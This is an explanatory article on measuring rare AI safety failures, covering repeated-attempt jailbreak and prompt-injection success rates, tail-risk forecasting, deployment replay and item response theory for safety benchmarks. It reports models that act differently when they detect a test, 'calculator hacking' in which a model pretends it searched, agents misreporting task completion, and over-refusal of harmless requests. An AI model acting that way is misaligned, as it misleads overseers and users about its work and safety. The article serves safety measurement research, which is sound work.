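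A prediction also applies only to the prompts it was based on. Feng and colleagues describe their α and β as properties of a particular set of prompts and a particular test, not as constants of a model. They found the method fairly steady when they fitted it to fewer prompts, with the average error rising from 1.7 points with all 159 prompts to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

The estimates are least certain for prompts with failure rates near zero, which determine what happens after very many tries. A hundred answers can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100,000 tries from one that never fails, because both will almost certainly show no failures. Yet the first has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 tries. SABER fills this gap by assuming that failure rates follow a Beta distribution, under which every prompt eventually fails. Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000 worked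 well in the test, but that isn't evidence that extrapolating to a million would.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the highest failure rate of any prompt was often only about 1% or 10%, and they got good fits only after adding a third parameter for that maximum. SABER's two-parameter curve always extends to a failure rate of 100%. Its recommended version starts from the measured share, which probably removes much of the error this causes.

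A grader's false alarms also build up over many tries. If a model answers a prompt safely all 1,000 times, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about one safe answer in 20,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. In Feng and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded on 97.55% of prompts after 1,000 tries according to one grader and 87.99% according to the other, so the share of prompts with no successful attack was about 2% by the first grader's count and 12% by the second's.

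SABER doesn't correct for this. It treats the attack, the model and the grader as one system, and Feng and colleagues checked its predictions against 1,000-try results from the same graders. The average error of 1.66 points therefore shows that SABER predicts grader flags well, but some flagged answers may not be real failures. Human review takes less work here than for an average failure rate, because a reviewer can stop reading a prompt's flagged answers after confirming one failure.

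The formulas also leave out anything that stops a user from trying again. Suppose that after each refusal a company closes the user's account with probability d. Each try then ends in a harmful answer, in a refusal and a ban, or in a refusal after which the user tries again. Only the harmful answer and the ban end the sequence, so:

chance of a harmful answer before a ban = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

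If a model fails to refuse a request 1% of the time, and each refusal carries a 5% chance of a ban, a user who keeps trying succeeds 17% of the time. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the user succeeds 2% of the time. Without bans, both figures would approach 100% with enough tries. Bans protect best on the prompts that fail least often, which are also the prompts that keep the overall success rate rising after thousands of tries. Bans do little against a user who can open new accounts, and they can't be applied to a model that people run on their own computers. A limit of 50 messages a day only slows the user, who can still make 1,000 tries in 20 days.

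### Hidden instructions in documents and web pages

Developers now publish some of these figures for prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys the instruction. Each try is usually a new attack on the same task rather than the same text sent again.

Earlier Claude models failed quickly under repeated attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every task had been equally vulnerable, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The slower rise is much as the power-law account predicts. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of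 the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with 200 when extra safeguards were added. In a coding setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives newer figures. Gray Swan ran the test with 1,804 known attacks on 37 scenarios. Anthropic has since released a successor, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

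| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models were tested with its blocking filters on, while the others may or may not have had safeguards beyond their standard ones, so part of the gap could come from the set-up. Fable 5.1's results rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

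These attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against a fixed set of attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. The card therefore also reports results for attackers optimized on the test scenarios themselves. This table covers Fable 5.1 and compares the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded with the share expected if every scenario were equally vulnerable. The probes, an added safeguard, check incoming material for hidden instructions.

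| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | If all were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no probes | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) | 13% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, no probes | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) | nearly 100% |
| Coding, earlier attacker, probes | 200 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 (45%) | 98% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 (95%) | nearly 100% |
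| Coding, stronger attacker, probes | 200 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 (90%) | nearly 100% |

The earlier attacker failed to break many scenarios in 200 attempts, even though its average success rate would have been enough to break them all if the vulnerability had not been concentrated in some scenarios, as it was in the harmful-prompt data. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters but kept only two scenarios from being broken. For Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, they cut successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%, and the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. A safeguard can block most attempts and still make almost no difference to somebody with 200 attempts, because even a 13% success rate is far more than they need.

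Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 40.30% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, a smaller share than on Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in all 40 of Sonnet's scenarios and in only 38 of Fable's. A difference of two scenarios could easily be due to chance.

In that test of Fable 5.1, a filter redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on an answer from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a success. This is reassuring about Fable 5.1 but less so about the product, since an attacker with many attempts will soon reach the weaker model.

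Anthropic considers these tests deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so that no single account shows a suspicious pattern.

A separate test of web browsing included ten attack attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts and at least once in 10 of the environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded. The rule of three applies here to the 110 environments, not the 1,100 attempts, so this result is compatible with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in up to about 2.7% of similar environments.

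## What a small test says about millions of conversations

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%, and over ten million it is 99.995%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries a day. At that volume, this model would fail thousands of times a day.

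By the rule of three, 1,000 safe answers to different prompts rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, so the model could still fail 3,000 times in a million queries. A developer can learn about rarer failures by extrapolating from the near misses in a small test or by studying real conversations.

### Forecasting from near misses

A per-prompt failure rate shows how close a model is to failing on that prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses these rates to forecast failures over many more prompts. Its forecasts cover new prompts from the same source, unlike SABER's, which cover more attempts at the same prompts.

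For n future queries, where p_i is the failure rate on query i, the method forecasts:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest p_i
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries with a failure rate above a chosen level, such as 50%
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ means multiplying over all the queries

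The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a failure rate of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 99.995%.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the failure rate p for each query in the test.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A rate of 0.1% becomes −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
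3. Take the ten highest scores and rank them. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000, and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, where the share is the fraction of queries that score at least that high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The forecast score is −(log n + b) ÷ a, and the forecast failure rate is e^(−e^(−score)).

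The conversion in step 2 means that the extended line can never give a failure rate below zero or above 100%.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a failure rate of 1%, the tenth worst has a rate of 0.1%, and the eight between them fall on the same line. The forecast is then:

| Number of queries | Failure rate of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 12.9% |
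| 1 million | 25.6% |
| 10 million | 40.3% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency, reaching a failure rate of 50% at about one query in 47 million. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate many queries, using the measured rates for ordinary ones and the line for the rarest. This example needs no simulation, because a million queries would include about 1,000 with failure rates of 1% or more, which makes at least one failure almost certain.

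Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, those values tend towards one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the share of samples above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern and support the assumption with an analogy to the way a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove that the line stays straight.

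### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

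| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

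The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average gap between forecast and actual rates was less than two percentage points, so many of those misses probably involved tiny rates, where a huge ratio makes little practical difference. The average error for the worst query fell with larger tests, from about a hundredfold with 100 test queries to about 22-fold with 1,000.

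The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all long superseded. Most of the experiments also used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for the failure rate. A computer can calculate that probability without sampling any answers, but the measure leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues measured failure rates by collecting 100 or 500 answers to each query, and the worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. So few answers can't measure very low rates, so the check provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

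The longest forecasts covered just under 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked the method for an extrapolation that large.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a given subject in the same way and then divided them into test and deployment sets, so the test was a fair sample of the deployment queries. Real users' queries are more varied. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while 90,000 later queries will contain about nine. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from less dangerous queries, and the forecast from the line through them can be far too low.

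Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

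An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but it is worrying that all eleven forecasts were underestimates, when Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only about a third of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis offers an explanation. Chance alone tends to push the forecast too high, because the usual way of ranking the top scores treats them as slightly more common than they are, which makes the line too steep. A missing kind of prompt or a tail that curves upwards pushes the forecast too low. The first effect may well be stronger with artificial queries from a single source, but the other two can outweigh it with real prompts.

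A better formula can't solve the problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until the forecast fits. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in one artificial setting, a password game, and about 14 in another, a maze with traps. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. Such training could teach a model to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking a password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in longer answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained one in none.

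### Measuring a very low failure rate

Any such forecast needs accurate failure rates for the riskiest test queries, and measuring low rates takes many answers per query. If a query has a failure rate of one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will all be safe.

Angell and colleagues get round this with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

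estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of harmful answers) ÷ (number of answers)

Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would include about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Those weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated harmful-answer rate of one in 10,000 for the original model.

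In tests on five small open models, this form of importance sampling gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling, from 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could replace the single harmful sentence that Jones and colleagues relied on, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could serve the same purpose. But the method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

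Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change its failure rate by several powers of ten. They took 7,725 such rewordings, measured the failure rates of 30% of them, and accurately predicted the chance that the highest failure rate among the rest would exceed various levels. This was easier than forecasting real use, because the measured group was over two-fifths the size of the rest, and a random split would have put rewordings of most requests in both groups.

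Researchers can also change how they choose test questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) draws more questions from the areas where a model tends to make mistakes, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate. An ordinary test of a few hundred questions would probably have given them all perfect or near-perfect scores.

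Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into more common steps. For example, they find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, then search among similar prompts for the longest tenth of those. Three steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals, and they used it to study excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so they warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

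### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most direct way to get representative prompts is to sample real conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They counted a failure when a user raised suicide or self-injury and received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. Ash's model can include these resources in its reply, and a separate classifier that monitors the user's messages can display them in a banner.

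A language model screened every conversation four times for signs of risk. Psychologists then read only the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had not already caught.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Screening runs needed for a flag | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged conversations | 576 | 224 |
| Caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
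| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed cases of risk | 45 | 35 |
| Cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Three failures in 20,000 conversations is a rate of 0.015%. All three involved self-injury without suicide risk. The sample contained at least three failures, but there may have been more, because psychologists read only 344 conversations and would have missed any failure in the 19,200 that the screening model did not flag. December's stricter rule also excluded conversations flagged in only one or two runs, so the fall from three failures to none may reflect the new rule rather than a change in the chatbot.

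The true failure rate could be considerably higher. Suppose the screening model and the classifier both missed another 100 conversations that involved risk, and Ash's model failed as often in those as in the confirmed cases (3 in 80). That would add about four failures and more than double the overall rate. Psychologists could check by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but even if they read 3,000 and found no failures, they could only conclude that the failure rate among unflagged conversations was below about 0.1%, which is nearly seven times the reported figure.

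Chance adds uncertainty. Even if the screening had missed nothing, the 95% Wilson interval for 3 failures in 20,000 would be 0.005% to 0.044%, or about 50 to 440 failures in a million similar conversations.

The rate also looks low partly because most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-injury. Stamatis and colleagues give a second figure of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no suicide or self-injury content in 264 of those. If all the conversations the classifier caught did contain it, 536 remain, and the failure rate among them is 0.56%, which is closer to what a user at risk would want to know.

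The transcripts came from users who had agreed to share them, and other users may discuss different things. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. They describe the three failures as edge cases, noting, for example, that one user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. That may well be fair, but a team with no stake in the product should repeat the audit.

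### Replaying conversations with a new model

An audit can only describe a system already in use, so OpenAI estimates failure rates before a release by replaying old conversations with the new model (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The software picks a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic, keeps the conversation up to that point, and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then checks the reply for known kinds of failure. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies to measure how accurate the prediction was.

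OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the actual failure rates. Across several releases, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

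That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because failure rates often barely change between models. The replay gave a better estimate than assuming GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, and a worse one for the other nine. It was more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate for 8 of 11 kinds. For changes of at least that size, across several releases, the replay correctly predicted whether failures would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused failures before.

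Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and in that case even a very large conventional test would give too low a failure rate.

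OpenAI says that its replay method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the imbalance, much as importance sampling does for answers. The conversations also weren't a sample of all use, because the researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, anything with an attached file, and users who had opted out of model improvement. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions.

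### Whether past use predicts later use

Forecasting and replay both assume that the test resembles what users will do later. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption by using GPT-5.4 to replay real conversations from before and after its release, then comparing the failure rates. The model and software were the same for both sets, so any difference had to come from the conversations. The rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

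Differences between the replay system and the real product caused larger errors. The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that gap came from these differences, which OpenAI says it should be able to reduce. Failure rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between models, although OpenAI was adjusting the product during that time.

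Much older conversations can still help predict failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five recent OpenAI models. Despite a gap of two to three years, the predicted failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Outside researchers can therefore estimate failure rates without a company's private data, at least for ordinary chat.

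For failures connected with agents, such as misreporting whether a task was complete, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds of failure. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from before agents were common, so it contains few situations where such failures arise.

Replaying an agent's work is also harder, because its next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had only basic information, another model mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When it could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past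 responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even so, new abilities can lead to uses that do not appear in any earlier conversation. In a review of cybersecurity incidents, including one that involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

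## What makes one safety prompt harder than another

A failure rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on child safety through the API, the model failed on 0.1% of single harmful requests but in 16% of longer conversations. To interpret either figure, readers must know how hard the test was, but testers use "hard" to mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of difficulty

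A homework helper might have one rule, that it must not do a pupil's graded work. Requests to it can differ in gravity (how much harm a failure would do), ambiguity (how unclear it is whether the request breaks the rule), pressure (how much the wording pushes the helper to break the rule or disguises the request's aim), and length (how many messages the conversation has).

| Request | Gravity | Ambiguity | Pressure | Length |
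|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write my whole final essay for me" | high | low | low | 1 message |
| "How would you answer question 4?" | low | high | low | 1 message |
| "Do my spelling exercise, or I'll fail and it will be your fault" | low | low | high | 1 message |
| Help with the final essay, one sentence at a time | high | high at first | low | 40 messages |

The request for a whole essay is as grave as any of these, but it is probably the easiest to refuse, along with blatant requests for help with something terrible. Child safety is among the gravest subjects in Anthropic's tests, yet Fable 5.1 failed on only 0.1% of single requests about it, compared with 5.33% of harmful requests in general. Less grave requests can be harder to handle consistently. Questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on those general requests, and the least stable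 prompts in Larsen's study asked for copyrighted text.

An ambiguous prompt can lead a model to help when it should refuse, or to refuse when it should help. The pupil asking about question 4 may want a worked example, which the helper should give, or an answer to copy. A test made of such prompts therefore has to count over-refusals as well as failures to refuse.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, but that alone probably doesn't explain Fable 5.1's results. If each message had failed at the 0.1% rate of a single request, a conversation would have needed about 174 messages to reach a 16% failure rate. Anthropic's reviewers, who read conversations on many subjects, found that the model sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to accept a harmful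 request presented as academic or historical. The longer conversations therefore combined length with ambiguity and pressure, and their failure rate doesn't separate the effects of the three.

### Expert ratings and estimates from results

Experts can rate the difficulty of each prompt before a test, much as clinicians in Cantor and colleagues' study rated how dangerous it was to answer each question about suicide. Alternatively, testers can give the prompts to many models and estimate each prompt's difficulty from how many models fail it.

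Expert ratings don't depend on any model's results, so a tester can use the same difficulty levels for years. But experts often rate how serious the harm would be, which may have little to do with how often models fail. They can also miss what confuses a model. For example, an older Llama model refused a question about stopping a Python process, which few people would have expected to be hard.

Difficulty estimates based on test results avoid that problem, but they depend on which models the tester chose. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of prompts from six safety benchmarks and warned against treating the values as fixed properties of the prompts. If half of an older group of models fail on a prompt but only 2% of a newer group do, the prompt will be rated moderately difficult in a study of the older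 group and very easy in a study of the newer one.

### The simplest item response model

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods that researchers developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For a safety test, the simplest version, called the Rasch model, is:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ describes how safely a system behaves, and b is the difficulty of a prompt. When the two are equal, the chance of a safe answer is 50%. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of a safe answer by e, or about 2.72. The formula has the same shape as the one for a single token that decides between refusal and compliance, with θ − b in place of the gap between logits. The model computes that gap, while θ and b are estimates from test results.

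Suppose a system has θ = 2. On an easy prompt with b = −3, θ − b is 5, so the chance of a safe answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−5), or 99.3%. This table gives the failure rates for that system and a slightly safer one on three prompts.

| Prompt | Difficulty (b) | Failure rate when θ = 2 | Failure rate when θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 0 | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 3 | 73.1% | 50% |

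A computer estimates the θ of every system and the b of every prompt by searching for the values that make the observed results most likely. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set the average ability of the tested systems to zero. This is another reason the same prompt can have different difficulties in different studies.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It tested up to 192 models on 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks, collecting one answer from each model to each prompt at temperature zero. With only one answer per model, a fitted probability of 90% means that about nine in ten models of that ability would answer the prompt safely. A single model's rate of safe answers over repeated runs may differ, so the fitted probability can't replace a per-prompt failure rate.

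### Whether all models find the same prompts hard

The Rasch model assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every system. It also assumes that every prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption about sharpness and rejected it on all eight benchmarks. They therefore used a model with one more number for each prompt, its discrimination (a):

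P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, which is enough to make the order of difficulty differ between systems. Suppose one prompt has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and another has a = 2 and b = 1. A system with θ = 0 fails 50% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. A system with θ = 3 fails 18% of the time on the first and 2% on the second, so the first prompt is harder for that system.

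Even this model places all systems on a single scale from less safe to safer. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared abilities across benchmarks, one scale explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. They called the three scales refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge that it isn't clear from the data whether there are two or three.

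The scale for refusal strictness matters most here. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to do well in SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark (a correlation of 0.89), but they tended to do badly on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of about −0.7). Harmful prompts are easy for a strict model and hard for a lenient one, and the reverse is true of harmless prompts. Averaging the benchmarks would hide this difference, and a model could raise its score on most of them by refusing more requests of every kind.

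This is a much stronger trade-off than Al Hasan and Biswas found in their 21 models, where the correlation between the two errors was −0.03. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because a true correlation of −0.7 would very rarely produce a result so close to zero, even with only 21 models. The two studies used different models and different harmful prompts, and either difference could explain the gap. The larger study is better evidence about models in general, but some models in the smaller one did well on both measures.

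A system's ability, θ, also depends on its settings. In one experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, which would raise the chance of a safe answer from 50% to 84% on a prompt with a discrimination of 1.

When the instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, ability (θ) rose by only 0.24 to 0.35, but models showed an unusual pattern of passing hard prompts and failing easier ones. A statistical check for such patterns flagged at least 90% of these runs, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every prompt, because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. The experiment used instructions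 to change the models' behaviour, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

### Reading a difficulty curve

A difficulty curve plots a system's failure rate against the difficulty of the prompts. Here are two invented systems, tested at five levels.

| Level | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 15% | 50% |

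The height of a curve at each difficulty level is the failure rate at that level. The slope shows how quickly the system gets worse as prompts get harder, and Y's curve is much steeper. When a curve is steep, results from easy prompts do little to predict results from hard ones. The slope is meaningful only if the levels are evenly spaced, and levels assigned by experts may not be.

The two curves cross between levels 3 and 4, so neither system is safer at every level. With equal numbers of prompts at each level, the average failure rate is 6% for X and 13.7% for Y. But if 90% of real requests were at level 1, 6% at level 2, 2% at level 3, and 1% at each of levels 4 and 5, X would fail on 1.3% of requests and Y on 0.8%. When a developer reports only an average, the result depends on how many hard prompts they chose to include.

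A tester can also report the level at which a curve crosses a chosen failure rate. The research group METR reports a similar measure for capability, a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. For safety, 50% is usually far too high a failure rate. The choice of rate can also change the ranking. X passes 10% between levels 4 and 5, later than Y, which passes it between levels 3 and 4. But X is already at 1% on level 1, while Y stays below 1% until after level 2.

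If the failure rate falls as the difficulty level rises, the levels probably measure something other than how hard the prompts are for the system. This can easily happen when experts set the levels by rating how serious each request is, because models may refuse the most serious requests most reliably.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to 100%, so the scores can no longer rank them. The three prompts in the Rasch example show why. A tester would need about 2,000 prompts like the easy one, 112 like the medium one, or 32 like the hard one for the expected difference between the systems with θ = 2 and θ = 3 to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual standard for a difference that chance doesn't easily explain.

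In general, a prompt gives the most information about a system when the system has a 50% chance of answering safely. The information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the chance of a safe answer. If discrimination is equal, one prompt with a 50% chance gives as much information about the system with θ = 2 as roughly 38 of the easy prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies. Those models' abilities, estimated with item response theory, still ranged from about 1.2 to 6.1. A model that scored 95.7% and one that scored 99.9% were nearly five units apart in ability.

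Much of that distance comes from the scale. Converting the two scores to log-odds (the logarithm of safe answers divided by failures) puts them 3.8 units apart, even without item response theory. These two models clearly differ, since one failed about 43 times and the other once. But a single failure in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.02% to 0.56%, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would add about ten failures to each model. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, even when the scale places them far apart.

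Difficulty estimates are more useful for choosing prompts. In adaptive testing, a computer estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative prompt for that ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that choosing about ten prompts this way, rather than ten at random, reduced the error in estimating a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard by 18% to 34%. With 50 prompts, the advantage had mostly disappeared, and random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

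A short test of this kind saves a lot of money, but it only predicts the score on the full benchmark, so if the full benchmark is a poor guide to real use, the short test will be too. Ten safe answers to random prompts would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Any more precise claim from ten chosen prompts assumes that the fitted difficulties are still right for a new model.

Saturated tests still give developers an easy way to catch regressions. If a model passed 99.9% of easy prompts before an update and passes only 97% after it, something has gone wrong.

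### What developers mean by a harder test

OpenAI has used a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set, created to measure further progress. It scores models on the share of answers that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests they fulfil. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took its challenging requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to make models fail. Astra handled these requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger came from the context and not from an explicit request. OpenAI therefore counts ambiguity as part of what makes a request challenging.

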